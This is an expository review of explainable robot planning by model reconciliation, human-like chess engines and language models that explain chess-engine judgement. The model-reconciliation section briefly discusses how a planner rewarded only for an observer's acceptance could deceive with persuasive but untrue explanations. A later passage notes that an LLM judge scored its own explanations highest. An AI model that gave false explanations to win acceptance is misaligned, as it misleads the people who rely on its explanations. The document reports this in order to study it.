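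### Correcting the observer's model

If the robot keeps its optimal plan, it can try to explain why the plan is optimal. Listing every difference between the two models would do this, but most of the list might have nothing to do with the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues look for the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan optimal in the observer's model too. They call this model reconciliation. The method first splits both models into single facts, such as "driving requires a tucked arm", and then searches as follows:

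1. Start with the observer's model and no corrections.
2. Find the cheapest plan in the current model. If the robot's plan works there and costs no more, stop and report the corrections made so far.
3. Otherwise, create new versions of the current model, each with one more correction. A correction either adds a fact from the robot's model or removes a fact that the robot's model does not contain.
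4. Of all the versions not yet tested, take one with the fewest corrections and return to step 2.

The search tries smaller sets of corrections first, so it reports the smallest set that works. For Fetch, the only correction needed is that driving requires a tucked arm. The observer can then see that the four-action plan is optimal without learning anything about the torso.

This short explanation can stop working when the observer learns more. If the observer finds out that driving also requires a lowered torso, but still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan seems to lack an action. A longer explanation avoids this problem by including both that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that driving requires a lowered torso. The plan then stays optimal whatever else the observer learns from the robot's model.

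Every correction comes from the model that the planner used, so each statement in the explanation is faithful to that model. The explanation leaves out how the planner searched for the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this restriction, a planner could also deceive the observer with untrue explanations. A search that rewarded only the observer's acceptance would favor persuasive explanations, and some of the shortest might be false. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) devote a chapter of *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* to such deception, including how an agent that models people's beliefs could lie to them.

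In computer tests, the researchers deleted random facts from the model that represented the observer's understanding. When the models differed in ten ways, explanations needed only two or three corrections in block-stacking problems and one or two in planetary rover problems. In delivery problems with five differences, they needed four or all five. The search for an explanation also slowed as the number of differences grew. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

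The number of corrections is only a rough measure of how easy an explanation is to understand. Several sets of corrections can tie for the smallest. Users value some formally equivalent corrections more than others, according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field. The method also assumes that observers can work out the optimal plan once they have the right facts.

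### Extra steps or extra statements

A planner can combine the two approaches by changing the plan a little and explaining the rest. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, proposed choosing the plan π and the set of corrections E together, so as to minimise

$$|E| + \alpha\,[\,C(\pi, M_R) - C^*(M_R)\,]$$

|E| is the number of corrections, and the bracketed term is the plan's extra cost over the robot's optimal plan. The plan must work in the robot's model and be optimal in the observer's corrected model. The weight α (alpha) is the number of corrections the robot would make to save one unit of cost. This is another version of the combined reward P + λE, with the weight on performance instead.

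Suppose a robot can take a 10-step route through a corridor that the observer wrongly thinks is blocked, or a 16-step route that the observer already expects. The short route needs one correction and no extra steps, so its score is 1. The long route needs no correction but six extra steps, so its score is 6α. If α is below 1/6, the robot should take the long route. If α is above 1/6, it should tell the observer that the corridor is open and take the short route.

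Now suppose the 10-step route needs three corrections and a 12-step route needs one. The scores are 3 for the 10-step route, 1 + 2α for the 12-step route and 6α for the 16-step route. The 12-step route has the lowest score when α is between 1/4 and 1. Researchers call such a compromise a balanced plan.

With α at zero, the planner picks whichever plan needs the shortest explanation, though some explanation may still be unavoidable. When α is as large as the total number of differences between the models, it picks the robot's own optimal plan and makes the fewest corrections needed to explain it. In one demonstration, a rescue robot works in a damaged building, and a supervisor outside with an old map expects it to take a route that rubble now blocks. With a low α, the robot clears rubble from another route and makes one correction to the map. With a high α, it goes through a gap where walls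 have collapsed and makes three corrections.

The formula counts only the extra actions the robot takes and the statements it transmits. A rover on Mars might need a low α simply because its radio link is slow. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the formula ignores the effort people spend interpreting an explanation or examining an unfamiliar plan.

### What people made of the explanations

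Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested these ideas with people in a mock version of the rescue task. In the first study, participants played the robot. They saw the true map, a plan and a teammate's faulty map, which they corrected to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. Each participant explained 12 plans. Of the 22 participants, 12 had no further instructions and mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10 had to use as little information as possible and mostly produced the smallest sufficient set of corrections, as the search would. More participants agreed that map corrections were necessary than agreed that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, some of which compared the plan's cost with that of an obvious alternative.

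In the second study, 27 people played the supervisor. For each of 12 maps, they saw a plan and had to say whether it was optimal or merely workable. A right answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. They could also skip the map or ask for an explanation, which took 5 points off their score. High scorers received a bonus of up to $10 on top of their $10 fee.

Participants who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly gave the right answer afterwards. This is limited evidence that they checked the plan, because after a complete explanation the right answer was always "optimal", so someone who simply trusted the robot would also have been right. Incomplete explanations, which corrected only facts about the actions in the plan, were a better test. On several maps they showed that the plan would work but not that it was optimal, and participants generally recognised the difference. This suggests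 that people were checking the plans and not just trusting the robot.

The researchers also compared the robot's optimal plans with balanced plans and explicable ones. The averages show the exchange between words and actions:

| Plan | Corrections in the explanation | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | None | 16 |

Explicable plans had almost three times the average cost of optimal ones. If all three kinds were available on one map at these average costs, the balanced plan would have the lowest score for α between about 0.13 and 0.5. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from 124, 25 and 40 cases respectively and from different mixtures of maps.

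Participants asked for explanations of balanced plans about as often as they did for the robot's optimal plans. Both looked suboptimal on the supervisor's map. A balanced plan therefore performed somewhat worse in return for a shorter explanation, but was no less surprising at first sight. Participants made clearly fewer requests only when plans were fully explicable, and even then they asked about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the difficulty of working out whether a plan is optimal.

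Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased during the study. But every participant had access to explanations, so the increase could have come from seeing the robot repeatedly propose workable plans rather than from the explanations.

### Planners that use language models

Recent systems use language models to make the exchange more like a conversation. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a wheelchair with a robot arm. When a user asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model checks the robot's list of known objects, the objects it has currently located, and its available and blocked actions. It reports the first mismatch that would explain the problem, such as the robot not having detected the cup. The user can reply that the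 cup is there, and the system can suggest a better position for the wheelchair or add the cup to its model.

The team ran 40 recorded situations three times each. Explanations for missing objects matched the expected answer every time, and explanations for blocked actions matched in 78.8 per cent of cases. Some errors came from names in the robot's database, which listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas". The language model sometimes took this for an Ikea bag. A glossary of such names raised accuracy to 92.4 per cent. A model given the camera image but not the robot's internal models did considerably worse. These tests measure whether an explanation is faithful to the robot's models. Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study, so nobody knows how well users understand the answers or how often their corrections help.

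Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, did test people, although with a different kind of explanation. Their 131 participants planned a family's afternoon that was too short for all the activities. Each activity was worth points, and a conventional planning program worked out which sets of activities were impossible together. If someone asked how to find time to cook dinner, for example, the answer might be to drop the children's sports match. One group chose from fixed questions and got answers from templates. The other typed their own questions or picked suggested ones, and language models translated between the participant and the planning program.

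After up to 15 minutes, the language-model group averaged 20.8 points out of a possible 27 and the template group 20.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. The language-model group still rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. As with the advice from top performers in *Tips From the Top*, people felt helped without a matching measurable gain. In the language-model group, participants who asked more questions scored somewhat higher, but more motivated people may both ask more questions and score higher. Both groups got the same kind of information from the planner, so the study tests conversation as a way to deliver explanations. Fouilhé and colleagues left out a group without explanations because an earlier study had already found that explaining conflicts between goals helps.

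### When the observer's model is unknown

The main objection to explicable plans and model reconciliation is that both require the robot to have the observer's model. In their 2017 paper on reconciliation, Chakraborti and colleagues accept that a robot would have to learn this model, but assume it is available in the same format as the robot's own. They could meet this assumption in their experiments by giving participants a map. Besch and colleagues consider it unrealistic for assistive robots, because users would have to describe everything they believe about the robot and its surroundings.

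The five different expectations about HERB suggest that a standard model of "the user" is a poor substitute. A robot's looks can also change what people assume. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) compared three household robots and found that people more often expected explanations that referred to mental capacities when the robot looked more human.

One response is to find an explanation that works for several possible observers, though it tends to be longer. Suppose the 10-step route in the earlier example runs through four corridors. The observer wrongly thinks one of them is blocked, and the robot's planner has no information about which one. To be sure of correcting the mistake, the robot has to mention all four. The score of the short route rises from 1 to 4, and the choice now switches at α = 2/3 instead of 1/6. For any α between those values,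 the robot takes six extra steps only because it lacks information about the observer.

The format of the model is a further obstacle, because the corrections are statements about named actions and facts. According to *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026), such methods do not carry over to planners that steer through continuous space with uncertain results. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), which deals with tasks that mix separate actions and continuous change, also questions whether an explanation has to prove that a plan is optimal. No algorithm can find the optimal plan for every such task. People may well accept a plan that is good enough, and the supervisors who asked about plans that were already optimal on their own maps were evidently not computing the optimum themselves.

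Besch and colleagues' system waits for the user to ask a question, so it doesn't need a full model of the user's beliefs. If the user asks why the robot can't grasp the cup, the question reveals a belief that the cup is within the robot's reach, and the system needs only that belief to find the mismatch. But the user asks after the robot has surprised them, so the question cannot help the planner choose an explicable plan in advance. A proposal in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) would let the person and the system correct each other over repeated exchanges, then count the changes still needed to make the person's final model accurate. That count would directly measure whether the person had learned how the robot works, but the proposal has no results yet.

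## Chess engines and what weaker players can use

The wheelchair user in Besch and colleagues' system can object that the cup is there, and the robot can correct its model. But if a chess player suggests a different move, the engine only outputs another line of moves and another number. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, said in a 2026 interview with the chess site Lichess that players can still disagree with an engine, but "we have lost the ability to explain why". *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the remark as a reason to have existing language models put an engine's judgement into words.

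Other researchers have changed the moves engines choose rather than adding explanations in words. Some of their engines play like people of a given strength, and others leave a weaker partner in positions the partner can handle.

### Predicting what a person would play

Chess sites have long offered weakened engines as opponents, usually by limiting how far ahead the engine searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this makes an engine play more like a person. They took positions from Lichess games and measured how often an engine chose the move the person had played, which is called move-matching accuracy. Fifteen versions of Stockfish with different search limits matched between 33 and 41 per cent of moves. Weakened engines mostly make different mistakes from people, and the deeper searches generally predicted human moves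 best, even for players much weaker than those versions.

Versions of Leela from different stages of its training did a little better, reaching 46 per cent at most. But each version was about equally accurate for players of every strength, so none resembled a particular kind of player.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained the same kind of network on games between people. They called it Maia and made nine versions, for ratings from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games. Every version predicted moves most accurately for players close to the level of its training games. The 1100 version's best accuracy was 50.8 per cent, and the 1900 version's was 52.9 per cent.

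Two later models, Maia-2 and Allie, take the players' ratings as an input, so one network covers all levels. For each move in the training games, let m be the move the person played, s the position and r the two ratings. The part of the training loss that concerns moves is

$$-\sum_i \log p(m_i \mid s_i, r_i)$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the person's move. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training lowers the total, so the model learns to put more probability on what people do, including their blunders. This is neither a performance objective nor an explanation objective. If the person overlooked a winning move, predicting that move counts as an error, and the loss does not depend on whether anybody can learn from the prediction.

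In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) reported accuracy for three groups of players. For each engine, the table gives the best result from the versions they tested.

| Players' rating | Stockfish | Leela | Original Maia | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 36.9% | 40.5% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 39.8% | 44.5% | 52.6% | 54.2% |
| Over 2000 | 44.6% | 48.7% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

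No model could correctly predict close to 100 per cent of players' moves, because even the same player does not always choose the same move in the same position. The strong engines also catch up as the players improve, since good players find the best move more often.

Maia-2 was only slightly more accurate, but it was a clearer improvement for teaching. A coach would like to know which moves a player will soon be able to find. The original versions were a poor guide to this because each was trained separately, so one might play the right move, the next might miss it, and the one after that might play it again. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in about 1 per cent of positions for the original Maia and 27 per cent for Maia-2. They did not force the model to be consistent in this way, because players at neighbouring levels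 may really differ.

Accuracy has continued to rise. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on 884,049 positions from blitz games. The original Maia matched 51.6 per cent of the players' moves, Maia-2 52.0, Allie 55.7 and the paper's own model, Maia-3, 57.1. The comparison is a little unfair to Maia-2, which learned from slower games. Maia-3 improved most on very strong players, predicting their moves up to five percentage points more accurately than earlier models that did not search. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for weak and intermediate players has a ceiling of around 50 per cent, because these players' moves are simple but inconsistent.

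A model can also imitate one person. According to *Matilda* (2026), adapting the original Maia to an individual raised accuracy by four or five points but required at least 5,000 of that player's games, while a newer method needs only about 20. The paper also describes a Go network from the KataGo project that predicts human moves for a given strength and historical period.

### What imitation costs in strength

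An engine that imitates people is weaker than Stockfish by design. But the early imitators were also weaker than the strong players they imitated. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, tested several versions of Allie, along with the original Maia, in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Each version was meant to be an even match for its opponent, except for one that always aimed at a rating of 2500. From the results, the researchers estimated how strongly each engine had played:

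| Engine | Strength against 1100-rated players | Strength against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Original Maia | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie with a fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 |

Maia's highest version imitates players rated 1900, so its result against the strongest players is unsurprising. Allie had a setting for 2500 but played 364 points below that level. A player that much weaker than its opponent can expect to score about 0.11 per game.

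Part of the loss came from Allie drawing its moves at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities, so it sometimes played an unlikely one. The version that always played the most likely move for a 2500-rated player did better, reaching a rating of 2260, but that was still well short of 2500. Strong players calculate before they move, and a network that makes a single guess at their move can miss what they would have seen.

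Adaptive search restored the missing strength. Allie also predicts how long a person would think about a position, and the adaptive version searched in proportion to that prediction, simulating an average of 50 continuations per move. The fixed version simulated 50 for every move. Against the strongest opponents, the adaptive version performed about 200 rating points better than the fixed one.

Search did not make Allie's play less human, either. Allie matched 55.9 per cent of people's moves with search and 55.7 per cent without, and the improvement appeared at ratings of about 2300 and above. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, however, had found that even a small search lowered the original Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 points. They tested it on weaker players and used a different method, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Playing better can be part of imitating experts, but it usually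 isn't part of imitating beginners.

Time pressure can reverse the relationship even for good players. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two similar models to imitate human players, but gave only one of them access to the players' clocks. When people had more than half their time left, their moves were on average 60 centipawns worse than the engine's best. With less than 5 per cent left, they were 136 centipawns worse. Under that time pressure, the model without the clock played about 15 centipawns better than the human average, while the model with the clock was within 2 centipawns of it.

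In positions with very little time left, people blundered 11.6 per cent of the time and the model with the clock blundered 11.4 per cent of the time. When Dziwniel and Lu kept the positions the same but replaced the true clock readings with comfortable ones, the model's rate fell to 9.0 per cent. The true readings therefore made the model more like people but worse at chess. A larger version predicted moves more accurately than Maia-3, by 1.3 points over all positions and by 4.9 points in severe time trouble. The difference was only 0.4 points under the conditions Maia-3's developers had designed it for, which excluded fast games and time scrambles.

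Monroe and colleagues are more optimistic, and say that strength and human play "need not be opposing goals". Their evidence is that one network design served both. It became Maia-3 when trained on human games. The same design, trained on games Leela had played against itself, made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger than an older type of network of similar size did. In one match of 2,000 games, the new version won 846, lost 223 and drew the rest. That is a large gain for an engine this strong. But the two uses involved separate networks with separate training targets. The result shows that a better design can improve either ability, but not how much strength a single network would lose if it were trained for both.

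### Playing well for a weaker partner

A human-like engine may be a pleasant opponent but not much help, because an engine that imitates an 1100-rated player also makes an 1100-rated player's mistakes. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tried to build engines that play well and leave positions a weaker player can continue from. The invented pupil has the same problem and should play move B because move A needs nine exact follow-up moves.

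They used two team formats, in which a strong engine and a weak one play as partners against another such pair. In the tag-team format, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it, and the partners cannot consult each other. In hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with a piece of that type. People also play hand and brain. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that with a weaker partner, he often picks a move that suits the partner rather than the best one.

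The weak partner on both teams was usually the 1100 version of Maia, which plays like someone in roughly the bottom fifth of Lichess players. The opposing strong engine was a small version of Leela, still far above human strength. Hamade and colleagues tried three replacements for Leela on their own team:

- The tree engine adds a search to Maia, so it looks ahead using Maia's expectations of what will be played.
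- The expector engine works out what is likely to happen if the weak partners have to move soon.
- The attuned engine is a copy of Leela with further training on games in the team format.

In the tag-team format, the expector considers the next two half-moves after its own. Each could fall to the strong or the weak member of a team, which gives four equally likely sequences. If w(m, s) is the probability of winning after move m and sequence s, the expector chooses

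$$m^* = \arg\max_m \; \tfrac{1}{4} \sum_{s} w(m, s)$$

It needs a model of every other player at the board to do this. Leela, by contrast, chooses as if perfect play will follow.

All three engines' teams beat Leela's team in both formats, scoring above the 50 per cent expected of equal teams. The expector did best in tag-team, with about 66 per cent, and the tree engine did best in hand and brain, with 60 per cent. Without partners, the expector scored 14 per cent against Leela and the tree engine 0.5 per cent. The attuned engine's tag-team version scored 12.5 per cent and its hand-and-brain version 4.5 per cent.

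Playing strength therefore did not predict which engine would be the better partner. The tree engine was much weaker than the attuned one in ordinary chess but outscored it in both team formats. Being weak did not help by itself, though. When Hamade and colleagues had Maia play hand and brain without a strong partner's guidance, it scored only 40 per cent against Leela's team. A useful partner had to be strong enough to find good moves and take account of who would play next.

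In the tag-team games, the expector's own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. Their weak partners were identical copies of Maia, but the expector's partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21. The difference between the two copies of Maia was about four times the difference between the expector and Leela.

Some of that difference came from traps the expector set for the weak player on the other team, whose next move became 1.38 points worse as a result. The attuned engine set smaller traps, and the researchers found no sign that it improved its own partner's next move. In hand and brain, the tree engine's choices of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse, but it won by causing bigger mistakes on the other side. A coach who wanted an engine to keep positions simple for a pupil could not rely on the team score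 alone, because some of these engines scored well by making positions difficult for opponents.

The benefit also depended on planning for the right partner. Hamade and colleagues paired the expector with models of 23 individual Lichess players, but it still planned for a generic Maia of similar strength. Its median score fell to 53.3 per cent, though it won by a statistically reliable margin with 18 of the 23. When the partner was a weakened Stockfish of about Maia's strength, engines designed for Maia lost. Two players with the same rating can make quite different mistakes, so a rating doesn't fully describe a partner.

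All the weak partners were programs, and the experiment tested only whether they did well from the positions they were given. Hamade and colleagues propose this as a measure of interpretability, counting an action as interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up effectively. This definition is useful for handing over control, as when a driver has to take the wheel from a self-driving car. It is a weaker test of teaching, since a pupil who wins more often from easy positions may play no better without the engine.

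### Learning from an engine's moves

In the edited text of his Lichess interview, Anand also credited engines with evening out knowledge of openings, the first moves of a game. When he was young, groups of specialists, many of them Soviet, knew things about an opening that others could not easily find out. He estimated that a player who follows an engine's suggestions in an unfamiliar opening is now "60% of the way". He recalled that Efim Geller, a grandmaster of an earlier generation, reportedly needed about six months to learn a new opening. Anand thinks a player can now learn the moves in two hours, although the finer points take longer.

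This is one champion's impression, and opening preparation suits engines particularly well. A player can look up the moves at home and remember them, and many opponents will play into the same positions. Understanding why the moves work matters more once the opponent does something unexpected. Anand said in NDTV's *Deep Understanding Of Data True Differentiator In Modern Chess* (2026) that players receive so many new conclusions from computers that they struggle to make sense of them.

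Cui and colleagues compared two kinds of help for language models playing 100 chess puzzles. One was a tree of moves from Stockfish, giving the best move against each of the opponent's three strongest replies at every turn. The other was a list of the puzzle's themes, such as "fork", an attack on two pieces at once. They used Stockfish to estimate the player's chance of winning at the end of the puzzle, against an opponent that chose the replies the player handled worst.

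| Help | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 20% |
| List of themes | 61% | 32% |
| Tree of moves | 85% | 60% |
| Stockfish playing by itself | 88% | 88% |

Both players are OpenAI models. The tree helped each of them far more than the themes did, and it brought the stronger model close to Stockfish's own result. The weaker model often went wrong even when given the right moves, so a player needs some skill to use even a list of moves. However, the tree was for the same puzzle the player was solving, so the test measured how well a player could follow the engine. A player could score well by copying every move without learning anything for the next puzzle.

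Ideas that apply to new positions would be more valuable. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas in AlphaZero in a study of concept discovery and transfer, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Tang and colleagues cite research on AlphaZero as showing that it contains chess knowledge that people lack but can learn. If so, suitable teaching could close part of the gap between players and engines. How much it would help is harder to establish, because people often improve at a type of puzzle just by practising it.

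The large experiments with human-like engines did not measure whether players improved. Zhang and colleagues tested whether Allie gave people an even game, and asked them afterwards what they thought of it. Several liked its human style, though many complained of blunders late in the game. Tang and colleagues randomly assigned people on Lichess to play the original Maia or Maia-2, and found that 40.3 per cent of those who played Maia and 41.2 per cent of those who played Maia-2 wanted another game. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of how engaging the two engines were, but people may enjoy playing an opponent that teaches them nothing. Dziwniel and Lu have not yet tested their model with people.

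Developers also did not reward any of these engines for a student's later results, although some have done so with language models that teach. The engines may still help coaches. For a coach like Vidonyak, who composes exercises with an engine, a model like Maia-2 could estimate which positions a player of a given rating is likely to get wrong, which Stockfish's evaluation does not show. The coach would still have to check whether the student handles such positions better a month later.

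## Putting a chess engine's judgement into words

A coach who shows a student an engine's best move still has to explain its purpose. Several teams have tried to automate this explanation by joining an engine to a language model. Such a system can lose chess knowledge if the language model receives only a short summary of what the engine computed, or if it receives much more but still writes something false.

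### How QUEEN learned to write about chess

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton built QUEEN from two existing networks. One is Leela, which plays very strong chess even without searching ahead. The other is SmolLM3, a general language model with three billion parameters and little or no training in chess. Leela represents a position as 64 lists of numbers, one for each square. The team inserted 16 connecting blocks between the language model's layers so that the model can use these numbers each time it writes a word. The blocks read from Leela's early layers as well as its last one, so the language model gets intermediate results along with final ones.

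At first the language model can make nothing of these numbers. The team trained it to read them with questions whose answers a program could compute exactly, in four stages:

1. What is on the board? For example, which pieces stand on the g-file?
2. What can the pieces do? For example, which of them can give check?
3. What will be on the board after a given sequence of one to eight moves?
4. What will the pieces be able to do after such a sequence?

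This training changed only the connecting blocks and a set of new symbols for squares and pieces, which distinguish the chess bishop from the clergyman. Afterwards the system answered 96 per cent of the hardest questions correctly and about 99 per cent or more of the others. When the team left out the questions, or replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces, the resulting model was rated 514, the same as a model that lost every game.

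The model also needed examples of chess analysis. GPT-5.6-Sol analysed 15,000 positions for about $650. Each analysis included a discussion, a best move, a main line, a few promising moves and an evaluation. The team kept the 8,602 analyses whose recommended move was legal and lowered the expected win rate by no more than ten percentage points. After training on these, the model could write an analysis in the right form, but it still recommended many weak or illegal moves.

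Most of QUEEN's strength came from a loop that the team ran seven times. Each round works as follows:

1. Collect about 400,000 positions from human games, puzzles and the model's own games against Stockfish.
2. Have the model analyse each position and name three promising moves. If Stockfish considers all three mistakes, replace the worst with Stockfish's own choice.
3. Have the model analyse the three positions that these moves lead to. If it recommends a mistake in one of them, start again from that position, up to five times.
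4. Have a second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merge the three analyses into one analysis of the starting position, without adding any chess content of its own.
5. Find the first move at which the merged main line differs from the model's original one. Keep the merged analysis only if Stockfish prefers the new move.
6. Train the model on the analyses that remain, usually about 250,000.

The loop improves the model's prose in the same way that AlphaZero's training improved its moves. The merged text explains why one move was chosen and the others rejected by describing what happens after each. Training on that text teaches the model to write immediately what it could previously write only after seeing the next position, and each further round can extend this by another half-move.

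### Strength and coherence after seven rounds

To rate a model, the team had it play 32 games, four against each of eight engines. The table shows how the rating developed.

| Training | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 1782 | 2024 | 2187 | 2346 | 2539 | 2434 | 2559 | 2697 |
| Variant started from templates | 2115 | 2432 | 2476 | 2497 | | | | |

QUEEN gained 915 Elo points and finished close to the median grandmaster's rating. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the strongest commercial model in the comparison, was rated 2201, and GPT-5.6-Sol was rated 2071. By the Elo formula, QUEEN would average about 0.95 points per game against Gemini-3.1-Pro and 0.97 against GPT-5.6-Sol. The drop in round five may mean little, because chance could easily shift a rating by 80 points over 32 games against such unequal opponents.

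For the variant in the second row, a program rather than a commercial model assembled the initial examples from templates, using the hand-written evaluation rules of older Stockfish versions. The variant started 333 points higher and was still 151 points ahead after three rounds, so QUEEN's playing strength doesn't depend on getting its initial examples from GPT-5.6-Sol.

GPT-5.6-Sol rated the quality of the explanations from 1 to 5 on fluency, structural coherence and conceptual coherence. Structural coherence concerns the moves and variations in the text, and conceptual coherence concerns the ideas, such as whether a move described as a fork really attacks two pieces.

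| Model | Rating | First move sound | Whole main line sound | Structural coherence | Conceptual coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% | 3.51 | 2.76 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% | 3.51 | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 2.82 | 2.94 |

The judge's instructions define a conceptual score of 2 as meaning that the claims about themes are mostly false, and a 3 as meaning that the analysis is generally right but contains serious errors. QUEEN's score falls between the two and below that of GPT-5.6-Luna, which QUEEN would beat in almost every game. Bhaskar and colleagues say QUEEN's explanations approach GPT-5.6-Sol's in coherence, which fits the structural score but not the conceptual one.

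A likely reason is that the loop checks only moves and evaluations. If an analysis recommends a good move but wrongly calls a knight's square an outpost (a square from which pawns can't drive the knight away), the program keeps the analysis, the merging model copies the claim because it isn't allowed to correct the chess, and the next version trains on it. QUEEN also started with few good examples of such ideas.

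GPT-5.6-Sol, the judge, scored its own explanations along with the others and gave itself the highest conceptual score, which complicates the comparison. It is also a much weaker player than QUEEN, although it was given Stockfish's best lines. Human grandmasters might well rank the explanations differently.

The team published a chess rating for every round but coherence scores only for the finished model, so readers can't tell whether the explanations got worse as the play got better. The team says the loop improves structural coherence, but confirming this would require scores from earlier rounds. Conceptual coherence was low at the end, but it could have risen, fallen or stayed near the level set by the initial examples. Having the same judge read analyses from the seven earlier versions would settle much of the question.

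### What the gap between QUEEN and Leela measures

Leela on its own is stronger than QUEEN. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) rated an earlier Leela network, BT4, at about 2810 without search. QUEEN contains a later one, BT5. If BT5 were also at 2810, it would be 113 rating points above QUEEN, and QUEEN would score about 0.34 per game against it. This is only a rough guide, because the two teams rated their systems in different sets of games.

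Several things besides explaining contribute to the 113-point gap. The language model that chooses QUEEN's moves has had far less chess training than Leela. Its training was also probably unfinished, since the last round added 138 points. Writing the analysis may even help QUEEN play, because the analysis comes before the recommended move and can serve as a chain of thought.

To measure whether explaining weakens QUEEN's play, a team would have to train the same language model, with the same connection to Leela and the same positions, to output only a move. If that version played better than QUEEN, the difference would be the effect of explaining. Bhaskar and colleagues tested versions without Leela and without the question stages, but not a version without explanations.

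They describe the gap as a form of verbalization debt, the performance lost when an expert system's knowledge has to be conveyed in words. Harini and colleagues measured this debt in a much better controlled experiment, which compares a language model that receives an engine's knowledge as numbers with one that receives it as words. They measured it at a different point in the system, however, because QUEEN receives Leela's knowledge as numbers and has to put it into words.

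### Verbalization debt on six tasks

The system with access to the numbers is called LLAMIA. It has a text-only twin with the same 14-billion-parameter language model, BT4 network and training rewards. Both can query the engine about the current position or the position after a candidate move, and both receive a text with the engine's top moves, their probabilities and evaluations. LLAMIA also receives 32 lists of numbers, which a small network computes from BT4's next-to-last layer. The debt on a task is LLAMIA's score minus the twin's.

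| Task | Measure | Text only | Text and internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict moves by players rated 1100 to 1900 | Share of moves matched | 45% | 53% |
| Predict moves by grandmasters, players short of time and mismatched opponents | Share of moves matched | 39% | 49% |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty | Rank correlation | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Rank puzzles by how interesting people find them | Rank correlation | 0.08 | 0.52 |
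| Explain a single move | Word overlap with human comments (BLEU-2) | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Comment on a whole game | Rating by GPT-4o, from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. The paper gives two different figures for three of LLAMIA's scores. Its detailed tables give 57 per cent instead of 49 for the second task, 0.67 instead of 0.71 for difficulty and 50.3 instead of 45.8 for explaining a move. LLAMIA is well ahead of its twin on either set of figures.

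LLAMIA's advantage over the text-only version is smallest for predicting moves, where a list of the engine's top moves already includes many of the moves people play. Its advantage is largest for ranking puzzles by interest. The text-only version did hardly better than chance on that task, and using a larger language model didn't help. A LLAMIA with four billion parameters scored 0.38, compared with 0.08 for the text-only version with 14 billion.

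The extra numbers help because of what they contain. As Harini and colleagues replaced more of the 32 lists with lists from unrelated positions, performance fell towards the twin's level. When they filled the same slots from a network that encodes the board but doesn't play chess, performance was worse than with text from Leela on five of the six tasks and equally bad on the sixth. Removing the text and keeping only the internal states barely reduced performance.

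The two versions also came to use the engine differently. The text-only twin mostly adopted the engine's top recommendation, whatever the task. When LLAMIA commented on games, it most often tried a hypothetical move, queried the engine about the result and compared the two positions, much as a human commentator explains why a tempting alternative fails.

Harini and colleagues conclude that putting an engine's knowledge into words is a structural bottleneck. Their experiment shows this only for one kind of summary, about 150 tokens (words or parts of words) long. A longer text could list every legal move with its probability and the evaluation of the resulting position. Some of the debt on the interest task may therefore come from what the summary left out rather than from what words cannot express.

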